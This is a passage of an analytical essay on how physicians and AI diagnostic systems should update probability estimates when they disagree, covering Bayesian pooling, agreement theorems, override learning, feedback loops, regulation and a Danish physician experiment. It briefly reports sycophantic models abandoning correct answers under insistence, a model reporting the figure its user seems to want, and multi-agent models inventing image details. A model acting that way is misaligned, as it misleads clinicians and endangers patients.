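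The model should weigh an argument on its merits, whoever makes it. If it can do that, it doesn't need to tell experts from novices. Selection is still a problem, because a physician who thinks 50% is too high will look for reasons to lower it, and most patients' records contain something that could be used as one. A sensible precaution is to have the model look for the best argument on the other side before it revises. Giving a reason also doesn't reliably help a model judge a suggestion better. Lopez and colleagues found that adding a rationale to a wrong suggestion made some models more likely to accept it and others less likely.

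The difficult case is when the physician objects without giving a reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests models with two kinds of follow-up message. In one, the user only insists that the answer is wrong, and in the other, the user gives evidence for the right answer. The paper treats giving in to insistence as a failure and revising on evidence as a success, and concludes that training should make models less likely to give in without impairing their ability to revise on evidence.

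That division is too simple for clinical practice. Shapira and colleagues used general multiple-choice questions, where the user has no information that the model lacks, so an unsupported "you're wrong" is very weak evidence. When a physician has examined the patient, their objection summarizes, though poorly, evidence that the system may lack. The system should weight that objection by how accurate the physician's past judgments have been. If nobody knows how accurate they were, the system has no sound basis for choosing a weight.

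The system can still ask what the physician found. The answer may give it a finding or an argument, which is easier to assess than disagreement alone. It should then base its revision on that information instead of on the disagreement. If the system has moved to 33% because the physician disagreed, and then learns that the physician disagreed because of the examination, moving again to 20% would count the same evidence twice. So would moving again because the physician repeats the objection.

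Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time. The patient's outcome doesn't determine whether the revision was justified, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can happen to be true. If a physician objects without giving reasons and the scan shows no clot, it doesn't follow that the system should have lowered its estimate of a clot to zero. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to assess this by comparing a model's changes of credence with what Bayes' rule requires, using measures that don't require knowing the right answer. A hospital could apply the same idea to conversations about patients whose diagnosis was never settled.

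### Keeping the first estimate on display

A compromise is for the system to revise its estimate but keep the original beside it. The screen might show "50% from the records" and "33% after adding your examination", along with the finding that caused the change. The first figure still serves as an independent check, and a colleague who joins later can see how much the estimate changed and why. If the only reason shown is "physician disagreed", the colleague knows to treat the revised figure with caution.

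The system has to give its first estimate before it receives the physician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily, because a model that has been given the clinician's reasoning may repeat it in what looks like its own analysis (*content steering*).

Showing both figures can also mislead physicians. A physician who started at 11% might treat the 33% as new evidence and combine the two to get 20%, which counts the examination twice because the 33% already reflects it. Another might average 50% and 33%, although the second figure already includes everything in the first. The original can also go out of date, and a prominent 50% is a distraction after a clear scan shows no clot. The display therefore needs to label what each figure includes and mark the revised one as the current estimate. Physicians who want a second opinion to combine with their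 own should use the original.

### What formal belief revision adds

Logicians have studied revision without probabilities. In the theory that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, someone accepts a set of statements, receives new information, and has to restore consistency. The theory consists of *postulates*, conditions that a reasonable revision should satisfy. The *success* postulate requires that the person always accept the new information. If the old statements imply that there is a clot and the new information is that there isn't, the person has to give up at least one of the old statements.

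The success postulate is a reasonable idealisation if the information is certain, but not if the source may err. Under it, the system would have to accept whatever a physician said, even if the physician had opened the wrong patient's chart. The postulate could be kept by having the system accept only that the physician *said* there was no clot. That is harmless, but the likelihood ratio is still needed to determine how far the system should believe the physician.

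Rago and Martinez, in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, adapt the postulates to exchanges between people and classifiers. They assume that some other method has already described the classifier's behaviour in rules, such as "recent surgery and a fast heart rate: probable clot". The user's feedback is another rule, perhaps "fast heart rate soon after salbutamol: no clot". How much priority it gets depends on the setting:

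- While a developer is still building the system, trust is *credulous*. Feedback overrides existing rules, so the success postulate is suitable.
- When a group of experts is evaluating it, trust is *balanced*, and either the feedback or the existing rules may change.
- After release to a large number of users, trust is *sceptical*, and existing rules take priority.

For the last two settings, Rago and Martinez consider weaker versions of success. *Relative success* permits the system to accept the feedback in full or change nothing. *Weak success* requires acceptance only if the feedback is consistent with the existing rules. *Proxy success* requires the system to accept at least part of the feedback. For example, it might apply the salbutamol rule only to patients under 40. Rago and Martinez warn that partial acceptance can introduce bias, for example if the system adopts a rule only for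 an ethnic minority when the user meant it for everyone.

A hospital system in routine use should be sceptical when a physician disputes a general rule, but it can still readily accept a physician's finding about one patient. For example, it can accept that a patient's calf isn't swollen without revising anything it has learned about calves. The claim that swollen calves don't matter would contradict what it has learned, and one physician's word is a poor reason to change that for every future patient.

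Another postulate, *relevance*, allows the system to drop an existing rule only if that rule contributes to a conflict with the feedback. Correcting the salbutamol rule should therefore leave the surgery rule unchanged. Retraining does not guarantee this, because small changes in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in unrelated cases.

The approach has a large limitation, which Rago and Martinez acknowledge. It revises the rules that describe the classifier but not the classifier itself, so the rules can stop matching the classifier's answers. If a rule covers 200 earlier patients and the classifier's answers fit it for only 180, the match is 90%. Rago and Martinez suggest that such a measure could indicate when to retrain the classifier.

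### Learning from overrides

In the model of 100 patients, the physician is wrong in 18 of the 26 disagreements. A system retrained to copy the physician's verdict whenever the two disagreed would learn the wrong answer more than twice as often as the right one. When a scan later settles the question, it is better to retrain the system on the scan result than on the physician's objection.

For treatment there is often no such result, and *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from the overrides. In its example, the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes hospital admission less likely, for a 67-year-old with heart failure. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts,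 but she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Counting the responses gives two for the drug and one against, but only the internist's provides much evidence about whether the drug is right.

Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different change:

| Reason | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The patient admits to not taking a medicine | The information the system receives |
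| Judgement | An internist rejects the drug because potassium is high | The recommendation |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started the drug | The support that clinician gets |

Only an override based on judgement is a direct reason to change the recommendation. Clinicians don't label their overrides, so Singh and colleagues would infer the reason from patterns in the data. Asking clinicians when they override seems simpler and probably more accurate, though a busy clinician may pick the first option on the list, and few will volunteer that they don't know how to do what the system recommends.

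A system that ignores these differences may stop recommending a good option because it is difficult to carry out, which Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. They imagine that 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they lack the skill to start the drug. A system that counts every clinician equally will learn to recommend referral instead. They propose giving more weight to clinicians who are more capable in that area.

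Giving the capable clinicians more weight works only if the difference in weight is large enough. Suppose the weights are counted as votes. If the 15 capable clinicians get a weight of 1 each and the other 35 get 0.3, the vote favors the drug by 15 to 10.5. If the weights are 1.4 and 0.7, the vote goes against the drug by 24.5 to 21, even though each capable clinician still counts twice as much as each of the others.

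The weights are calculated circularly. Singh and colleagues estimate a clinician's capability from how well the current model of good treatment predicts that clinician's choices, then use the capable clinicians' choices to improve the model. If the respected clinicians share a bad habit, the system will learn it faster than if it weighted everyone equally. Singh and colleagues recognise this danger and would check the result against patients' outcomes, which requires careful causal analysis because sicker patients may get different treatment. The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, that has not yet reported its validation, so for now it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a proven method.

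### When a system's advice shapes its training data

A system trained on outcomes avoids copying physicians' opinions, but its advice affects which outcomes they record. Suppose that 1,000 patients have similar records and 100 of them have a clot, but the system estimates their risk at 4% instead of 10%. Reassured, physicians scan only 400 of these patients, chosen more or less at random, and find 40 clots. The database lists the other 60 patients with clots as having none. The recorded rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, so the system appears perfectly calibrated.

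If engineers retrain it on this database, it will learn 4% again. If physicians then grow more confident and scan only 200, the recorded rate will fall to 2%. Some of the missed patients will seek care again with worse symptoms, which partly corrects the record, but only if they return to the same hospital and someone links the two visits.

This kind of *feedback loop* can also make a good system look inaccurate. If a warning leads to prompt treatment that prevents the emergency, the database shows a warning with no emergency after it. A system retrained on such records may learn not to give the warning.

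Overrides can also create a feedback loop. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the system's referrals, so it stops recommending them. The override rate then falls because there is nothing left to override, which looks like success. To detect this, Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back recommendations that the system has stopped making, and comparing its advice with clinical guidelines. For embolism, a hospital could follow up the patients it didn't scan, or leave them out of the training data. Leaving them out is safe only if physicians choose whom to scan in a way that the engineers can account for.

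### A system that contradicts its earlier self

Retraining creates another problem for physicians, even when it improves the system. Suppose the system gives 50% for one patient in March and, after an update, 20% in June for another patient with the same relevant history and findings. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for the problem that even an expert can't tell why the two versions give different outputs for the same input.

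The lower figure may mean that the system has corrected an old mistake or made a new one. Clots may also have become rarer among the hospital's patients, so that the system applies the same evidence to a lower prior. Each explanation calls for a different response from the physician, but the physician can't tell from the 20% figure alone which is right. An update therefore makes the disagreement harder to resolve, because the physician now has to reconcile their own view with two versions of the system.

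Users also learn by experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Bansal and colleagues, cited by Hatherley, found that updates can sharply reduce the joint performance of people and machines until users adjust. A physician who has learned that the system overestimates risk in pregnant patients may keep discounting its estimates after engineers fix the fault.

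This objection to machines applies less to human colleagues, who also change their minds but can usually say why and influence far fewer patients. The advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which Hatherley mentions, seems to me a fairer comparison. It changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. The example supports Hatherley because unexplained changes in an influential source cause trouble whether or not a machine produces them.

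Hatherley considers several remedies. Developers could explain why two actual cases received different outputs, although such explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. They could issue an "update card" with each new version, but a list of general changes may not help with a particular patient, and frequent cards would add to a physician's workload. They could also aim for high *compatibility*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

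For instance, suppose the old version is right about 80 of 100 patients. The new one is right about 72 of those 80 and 16 of the other 20, so its accuracy rises to 88% and its compatibility is 90%. The new version gets eight patients wrong whom the old one would have diagnosed correctly, and an experienced user is most likely to be misled in those cases. Requiring higher compatibility would protect these patients, but Hatherley notes that it tends to reduce the overall improvement. It also requires knowing the right answers, which can be difficult for a condition such as sepsis that has no agreed definition or test.

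Running both versions side by side for a few weeks would at least show physicians where the versions differ. It wouldn't explain why, and it would give physicians one more number to deal with.

### What the regulators require

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must prevent biased outputs from feeding into such a system's later operation, or at least minimise the chance of this, and must take measures against any loops that remain. This clearly covers a system that updates itself from hospital records. The wording less clearly covers a fixed model that its manufacturer replaces every year with one trained on those same records, although this creates a feedback loop too.

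The same article requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. Such errors could plausibly include a language model abandoning a correct diagnosis because a physician insists. Manufacturers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Physicians would learn little from a figure for first estimates about the accuracy of estimates that the system has changed in response to an objection.

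Since a political agreement in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing has considered it settled that AI-enabled medical devices come under the high-risk rules. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the agreement postponed these rules for AI in medical technologies from August 2026 to 2 August 2028.

In the United States, manufacturers can send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for future changes to a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

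Healthcare Dive reports that the changes should be specific enough to verify. It also reports that manufacturers should say whether they will make the changes automatically or manually, and whether the changes will be the same for all devices or differ by site. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a system every six months on confirmed scan results and release the new version only if it passes a fixed test. Open-ended learning from physicians' overrides would be much harder to describe in advance.

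The label should also tell users that the device has an authorised plan, according to Healthcare Dive. A physician who reads it will know that the system may change, but the label won't help them decide which figure to believe when the estimate for a familiar kind of patient drops from 50% to 20%.

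## What happens when both revise, and then revise again?

Suppose the physician trusts the system completely, and the developers have built the system to adopt whatever estimate the physician enters. If both revise at the same time, the physician moves from 11% to 50% and the system moves from 50% to 11%, so they disagree by as much as before. A second round returns them to their original estimates.

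If the physician and the system took turns adopting each other's estimate, they would agree but lose evidence. If the physician went first, both would end at the system's 50%, and neither estimate would reflect the examination; if the system went first, both would end at the physician's 11%, and neither would reflect the records.

Moving part of the way also leads to agreement. If each moves halfway, they meet at 31% straight away. If the physician moves a tenth of the way towards the system in each round, and the system moves three tenths of the way towards the physician, they gradually settle at about 21%. That is three times as close to the physician's starting point as to the system's, only because the physician moved a smaller share of the way each round. The strength of the evidence plays no part. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) point out in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction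 Markets* that this kind of repeated averaging (the DeGroot model) implies correlation neglect.

### Counting the same evidence again

A physician and a system that combine their estimates correctly can still go wrong in the next round. In the version of the case where the examination pointed towards a clot, the physician started at 60%, the system started at 50%, and both correctly moved to 86%, or odds of 6 to 1. Now the physician notices that the system gives 86% too. Compared with the prior odds of 1 to 4, that looks like an opinion with a likelihood ratio of 24. If the physician treats it as fresh evidence, the result is

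$$6 \times 24 = 144$$

or odds of 144 to 1, which is over 99%. If the system treats the physician's 86% in the same way, it also ends up above 99%. Nobody has examined the patient again or opened another record.

The error grows quickly because each round squares the apparent likelihood ratio. In the original case, where the correct answer is 33%, repeating the mistake takes both estimates to 50%, then 80%, then 98%. An agreed estimate below the 20% prior would fall towards zero instead, and could soon drop below the 2% threshold at which Roy and colleagues would stop looking for a clot.

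The formula for combining two estimates still works in the second round if the denominator is updated. After the first exchange the two parties share all their evidence, so the denominator is now 6 rather than 1/4, and 6 times 6 divided by 6 is still 6. Few physicians will do this calculation, but one who feels reassured because the system has "also" arrived at 86% is counting the same evidence twice, though to a lesser degree.

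### Why ideal reasoners end up agreeing

Repeated exchange isn't always double counting, because the other party's reply can reveal something that their first estimate didn't. Mathematical results describe what happens when two ideal reasoners use everything these replies reveal.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in some event are *common knowledge*, then those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. The theorem holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

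The proof is a counting argument. Suppose 600 patients fit everything that is common knowledge. The examination divides them into groups with different findings. If it is common knowledge that the physician's credence is 11%, then it must be 11% for every group, because otherwise someone could still doubt the figure. So 11% of each group has a clot, and therefore 11% of all 600. The records divide the same patients differently, but by the same reasoning, if it is common knowledge that the system's credence is 50%, then 50% of all 600 have a clot. The two credences therefore can't both be common knowledge.

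One side can therefore estimate 11% and the other 50%, with both well calibrated, but only until each has taken the other's figure into account.

Merely knowing each other's estimates is not enough. Aumann shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which here can be four patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Patient D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a clot | Yes | No | No | Yes |
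| Examination | Normal | Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal |
| Records | Type 1 | Type 1 | Type 1 | Type 2 |

The patient is in fact A. The physician finds a normal examination, which narrows the possibilities to A and B, so the physician's credence is 50%. The system can narrow them only to A, B and C, so its credence is 33%. Each could work out the other's credence without asking. But the credences aren't common knowledge, because the system can't exclude patient C, and a physician examining C wouldn't know whether the system's credence was 33% or 100%.

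The system now announces its 33%, from which everyone can infer that the patient isn't D. The physician says 50% again. Although this estimate hasn't changed, it gives the system new information: with patient C, the physician would by now have dropped to 0%, so the patient isn't C. That leaves A and B, and the system's credence rises to 50%.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the number of possibilities is finite. They also showed that both people can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing.

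Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite series of stated credences could come from two perfectly rational people with some set of evidence. Two people could agree on 25% for several rounds and then both jump to 75%. One could be an expert whose credence never changes while the other's keeps going up and down. The only exception is that if one person claims to be certain, the other must agree at once. So even if the physician and the system swapped credences, that could be the start of a rational exchange, given suitable evidence. A reviewer can't tell from the figures in a chat log alone whether a system that never changed its credence was stubborn or right.

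### How long it takes, and what it assumes

One might suspect that people fail to agree only because the necessary conversation would take too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, set out expecting to prove this and found the opposite. For two ideal reasoners to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to exchange a number of messages of the order of

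$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

For the physician and the AI system to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases, they need at most about 1,000 messages. In the embolism case, a single exchange is enough. The limit doesn't depend on how much the two know, which surprised Aaronson, so a longer medical record doesn't require a longer conversation.

Aaronson also discusses how far ideal reasoners expect each other to move. Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice hears this and says 90%. If both are ideal reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because her own 90% already allows for whatever made him say 5%. Most people in her position would hope only to bring him up to 10% or 15%. Likewise, a physician who hears the system's 50% and replies with a carefully considered 33% should expect the system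 to move to about 33%. A physician who expects only a slight reduction must think that one of them is not reasoning ideally.

These results rest on strong assumptions, including a common prior. If the physician starts from 20% and the system from another hospital's rate of 11.7%, they can share every finding and still end up at 33% and 21%. Discussing this patient's evidence further will not close the gap. Aaronson observes that different priors usually have a history, such as different experiences, and that we can treat this history as different evidence added to an earlier common prior. A trained system's history is unusually easy to trace. The 11.7% came from its training data, and someone can replace it with the local rate.

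Honest reporting is another assumption. A physician who wants a scan tonight might enter 60% instead of 33%, and a language model might produce the figure that its user seems to want. The other side would then infer evidence that doesn't exist.

Each party must also know how the other's observations determine its estimates. Aaronson notes that messages are useless without this knowledge. Aumann gives an example with a coin of unknown bias, for which every rate of heads is equally likely at first. The probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 after one toss that lands heads, and also after four tosses with three heads. Someone who hears only "2/3" can't tell how many tosses it is based on, and may give their own tosses too much weight. Ideal reasoners can resolve this through further rounds, but hearing "three heads out of four" would resolve it for anyone.

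A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, similarly explains that agreement in Aumann's sense requires each person to work out what the other must have seen to give the number they did, rather than haggle toward a compromise. A human who tries this is likely to get stuck after a round or two.

### Agreement without perfect rationality

No physician or language model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so it matters how much of this holds under weaker assumptions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a physician and a predictive model that take turns giving estimates for one patient after another, with the true outcome revealed after each conversation. It replaces full rationality with a condition called *conversation calibration*. The model meets this condition if, among all the patients for whom the physician estimated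 a 30% chance of disease and the model then estimated 50%, 50% turn out to have the disease, and if the same holds for every other pair of estimates and every round. The physician's condition is the same with the roles reversed.

This is enough for agreement. The argument uses squared error, the square of the difference between an estimate and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). If half of those patients have the disease, the average squared error is 0.29 for the physician's 30% and 0.25 for the model's 50%. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap. So whenever the two still differ, the reply is more accurate on average than the estimate it answers. Because error can't fall below zero, large gaps can't continue for many rounds.

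Each round in which the two estimates differ by at least 10 points in at least a tenth of cases reduces the average error by at least 0.001. The average error starts at 1 or less, so there can be at most 1,000 such rounds. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, but it rests on a much weaker assumption. The final estimates are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

The condition is attractive because a hospital could check it by comparing final estimates with outcomes, without knowing how anyone reasoned. Suppose the physician first says 11% and the system says 50% for a group of patients, and a third of them have a clot. A physician who stubbornly stays at 11% fails the test, as does one who defers to the system's 50%, while one who moves to 33% passes. The test would also catch a physician and system who double count evidence and reach 99% for a group in which only 86% have a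 clot.

Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm that converts any predictive model into one that meets an approximate version of the condition, regardless of who the other party is. The algorithm works only on models, so someone would have to test whether real physicians come close to meeting the condition. The test needs a lot of data. If the physician and the model both round their estimates to the nearest 10%, each has 11 possible estimates, which gives 121 pairs to check in every round. The test also needs the true outcome, which the hospital often doesn't learn for patients it never scanned.

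Physicians who dislike giving percentages could exchange only recommended actions with the AI system, such as "scan first" or "treat tonight". The two count as agreeing when each considers the other's choice almost as good as their own. The guaranteed limit is then $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, where $\varepsilon$ measures the difference in benefit rather than probability.

### Agreement can waste information

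Neither set of theorems guarantees that the agreed estimate is the best one available. Suppose a disease is present exactly when two independent test results match, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. The physician sees one result and the system sees the other. Whichever result each sees, the other is equally likely to match it or not, so both put the probability of disease at 50%. They agree at once, and they would learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, however many times they did it. If either shared the test result itself, both could become certain whether the disease is present.

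Kong and Schoenebeck use an equivalent example with two coins and call the outcome *false consensus*. Medicine has less extreme versions. A systolic blood pressure of 110 is unremarkable, and so is a record of high blood pressure. But 110 in someone whose usual reading is 170 may be a sign of shock. If the physician has only the current reading and the system has only the patient's history, neither will have raised its estimate of the risk of shock, and their agreement will look reassuring.

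Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, because the evidence has to balance exactly. The LessWrong review illustrates this with two people who each roll a die in private and estimate the chance that the numbers match. With fair dice, both say one in six whatever they rolled. With slightly unfair dice, someone who rolls a six says 17.0% and someone who rolls a five says 16.8%, so the listener can work out the roll from the estimate. This is mathematically correct but of little help at the bedside, because the listener has to know the exact odds for each die, and a physician who rounds to the nearest 5% would give the same estimate for both rolls.

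In another of the review's examples, two people have each seen one toss of a biased coin, and each is 90% confident that it favours heads. They don't know whether they saw the same toss. The right figure is 90% if they did and 99% if they didn't, so after one of them says "90%", both should move to about 94%. A radiologist and a system that both report a probable clot are in much the same position until someone asks whether both reports are based on the same dark patch.

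Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agreement uses all the information under the same independence condition that justified multiplying likelihood ratios. The matching results violate this condition because, among patients with the disease, each result can be inferred from the other. Under a related condition, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that parties who come close to agreement also become accurate and stay close afterwards. Without that related condition, two people can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply.

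*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker condition, that whenever the pooled evidence would do better than giving every patient the same figure, at least one party's own evidence would do slightly better too. The matching results also fail this condition, because they are conclusive together but worthless separately. When the condition holds, a suitable exchange of estimates does at least as well as the best rule of a given type that uses both parties' information. One such type is a weighted sum of findings, much like the points in 4PEPS. A weighted sum can't represent the blood pressure case, in which one finding changes the meaning of another.

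Collina and colleagues also show why one round may not be enough. They construct a case in which each party's best estimate is a simple weighted sum, as is the best estimate from the pooled evidence, but no formula can recover the pooled estimate from the two initial ones, so further exchange has real value. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows, however, that when the parties exchange only recommended actions, the benefit of reaching agreement can shrink exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

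### False consensus among language models

Some medical AI systems already run such discussions internally, with several copies of a language model playing specialists who discuss a case and produce a joint answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six of these systems on six sets of medical questions, some with images. They identified ten recurring failures in a sample of 3,600 discussion logs, then used an automated auditor to look for them in 14,400 cases.

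Discussion didn't reliably help. Some systems beat a single model working alone, but many scored lower when the single model was already strong. The auditor found these failures, among others:

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| The answer gave undue weight to an agent's role | 28.76% |
| An agent contradicted its own earlier view | 18.53% |
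| An agent reported a fact or image detail that wasn't there | 16.63% |
| The final answer ignored contradictions in the reasoning | 5.48% |
| A wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view | 5.11% |

In one case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and the later discussion amplified the mistake. Agents also sometimes gave the same answer for incompatible reasons, and the system merged these reasons into one confident conclusion.

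The exact percentages deserve some caution. When medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgements, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 that it had missed. The 98.42% is also less serious than it looks, because a single instance is enough for a discussion to count, and an agent with nothing new to add may be right to keep its view. But the other agents may treat the repetition as support for that view.

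The systems gave undue weight to an agent's role in 35.30% of cases at the first attempt to combine the opinions and 68.75% at the third. Some of this rise may be due to selection, if the cases that reached a third attempt were harder. But the theorems give reason to hope for the opposite, since further rounds should bring out more of the evidence.

In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of consultation order. Their simulated patient was a child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection, and the dispute was whether the infection had caused them. Language models played a paediatrician, neurologists, psychiatrists and rheumatologists, who all wrote in a shared record. The team ran the same 16 consultations in six orders, three times each, and scored the paediatrician's belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10.

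The order of the consultations made a clear difference. The paediatrician's belief rose as the consultations accumulated. Rheumatologists, who were the most open to the idea, had the most influence when consulted early, and leaving them out kept the belief low. Early notes in the record kept influencing later opinions even when newer evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes weakened the effect.

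The effect of order looks like a fault, because an ideal reasoner would reach the same credence from the same evidence in any order. But this isn't a clean test, because changing the order also changed which evidence each agent saw. A specialist's laboratory tests became available only once someone had requested them. Moore and colleagues describe the scenario as illustrative rather than clinical, and it is a single invented case about an unusually contested diagnosis.

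### A physician and one model

Two parties can't form a majority that outvotes a correct minority, but either can still defer to the other's authority. In a conversation with a physician, the physician's role is what a model is most likely to overweight. The physician may also regard the model as the authority. If each gives way to the other's supposed expertise, they either swap positions or reach a compromise that depends on who gives way faster.

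Unlike the agents in the audit, a physician who disagrees with the system can go back and look at the patient's calf. Those agents argued over the same question and images, so another round could correct their reasoning but couldn't add a new observation. A physician and a model are also less likely to make the same mistakes than several copies of one model are, at least until they have read each other's opinions.

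The order of consultation matters even for this pair because they share a record. If the physician writes "embolism unlikely" at nine o'clock, and the system reads the note and lowers its estimate at ten, a colleague who takes over at midnight will see what look like two opinions against a clot, although both rest on one examination. If the system had given its estimate first, the record would have contained two separate opinions.

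## How do physicians revise in practice?

A physician who estimates 11% and sees the system's 50% should move to 33% under the rule for independent evidence. Few physicians will do that calculation during a consultation, and several research teams have measured what they do instead. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that physicians are badly prepared for the cases in which an algorithm could help most. An algorithm can correct a physician's mistake only by contradicting them, and physicians don't know how to use output that contradicts what they believe. The experiments partly support this argument, but they also show physicians following output they should have rejected.

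### One result under two labels

The cleanest measurement comes from the Danish experiment. At the end of 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote to every primary care clinic in Denmark and offered 500 kroner (about $78) for filling in a questionnaire on treating infections. The invitation didn't mention AI, so it had no special appeal for AI enthusiasts or sceptics. The 372 physicians who took part came from about a fifth of the clinics.

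Each physician read six short descriptions of women with urinary symptoms, estimated each woman's probability of a bacterial infection, and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a randomly assigned positive or negative test result and answered both questions again. For 193 physicians the result came from a dipstick. For the other 179 it came from an AI tool that supposedly predicted the laboratory culture from the patient's medical history and dipstick. Both groups read the same accuracy figures (80% sensitivity and 60% specificity), so by Bayes' rule the source of the result should have made no difference.

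A dipstick result changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, 7.6 points more than an AI result did.

Most of this gap comes from physicians who hardly used the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% revised their estimates by less than three points in at least four of their six cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. Among the remaining physicians, a positive AI result had as much influence as a positive dipstick. The average of about 11 points therefore describes few individuals well, because it combines physicians who used the AI with those who mostly ignored it.

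Huang and colleagues linked the physicians' answers to national registers. Those who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that relied more on telephone consultations and used microscopes less, but with 25 characteristics compared across only 179 physicians, one or two of the differences could be chance. Physicians who ignored the AI did not differ clearly from the rest in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI or the quality of their antibiotic prescribing.

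The physicians also explained in their own words why they used or ignored the AI. Those who used it often mentioned its accuracy, or that it drew on more data than they had in front of them. Those who ignored it more often expressed general distrust ("I don't trust AI yet") or complained that they couldn't see how it worked. Nobody mentioned legal liability. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because Danish compensation for medical injuries doesn't assign blame to individual doctors, so physicians elsewhere might answer differently.

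Before the experiment, the physicians put the dipstick's sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%, both lower than the figures they then received. The gap was nearly the same among physicians with an especially low opinion of dipsticks, so it apparently did not arise because physicians thought dipsticks were more accurate than stated.

Familiarity is harder to rule out. The physicians had used dipsticks for years, but had heard of this AI tool only a few minutes earlier. They might have been just as wary of a new blood test with the same accuracy, but the experiment didn't test this. All the physicians assessed imaginary patients, but one group also had to imagine the tool. A physician may reasonably give less weight to a product that doesn't exist, even when asked to assume that it has clinical approval.

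The claim that both groups should have moved equally needs a small qualification. The AI supposedly used the patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, and the descriptions also mentioned diabetes and insulin where they applied. A careful physician could therefore have discounted the AI slightly for using facts they had already considered. But the descriptions contained so little history that this can hardly explain a fall of 41%. The work is a discussion paper and has not been peer reviewed.

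### Reassuring results count for too little

At these accuracies, a negative result should change the odds of infection more than a positive one. Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly physicians responded to each. Applied to a physician who starts at 50%, their estimates give the following figures:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
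| Dipstick, all physicians | 68% | 23% |
| AI, all physicians | 65% | 35% |
| AI, only physicians who used it | 71% | 30% |

The physicians came very close to the correct answers with the dipstick. With the AI, they multiplied the odds by about 1.8 after a positive result and divided them by about 1.8 after a negative one, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. Even the physicians who used the AI gave its negative results too little weight.

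Huang and colleagues think the physicians were applying a rule they had learned. Medical training teaches that a negative result on a sensitive test helps rule out a disease, and Danish doctors learn this about the dipstick used in the experiment. The physicians had the same two accuracy figures for the AI, but they had not learned a rule for using them. If this is right, they did well with the dipstick partly from memory, and most physicians don't work out the strength of a result from its sensitivity and specificity.

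Another possible explanation is that physicians fear missing an infection and so are reluctant to accept reassurance from an unfamiliar tool. Huang and colleagues reply that this fear should make physicians respond less to negative results than to positive ones, but the two responses were almost exactly the same size. That match could still be a coincidence, so the explanation from training is plausible but not proven.

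The weak response to negative results also appeared in treatment decisions. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics dropped the plan in 40% of cases after a negative dipstick. They dropped it about 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI result, though this comparison rests on only 210 cases. Across all cases with a negative result, physicians prescribed antibiotics in 14% after a dipstick and in about 18% after the AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). There was no clear difference after positive results.

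Nobody can say which of these prescriptions were mistakes, because imaginary patients have no true infection status. But if the AI is as accurate as stated, physicians who discount its reassuring results will give antibiotics to more people who don't need them, which adds to antibiotic resistance.

### Counting one test twice

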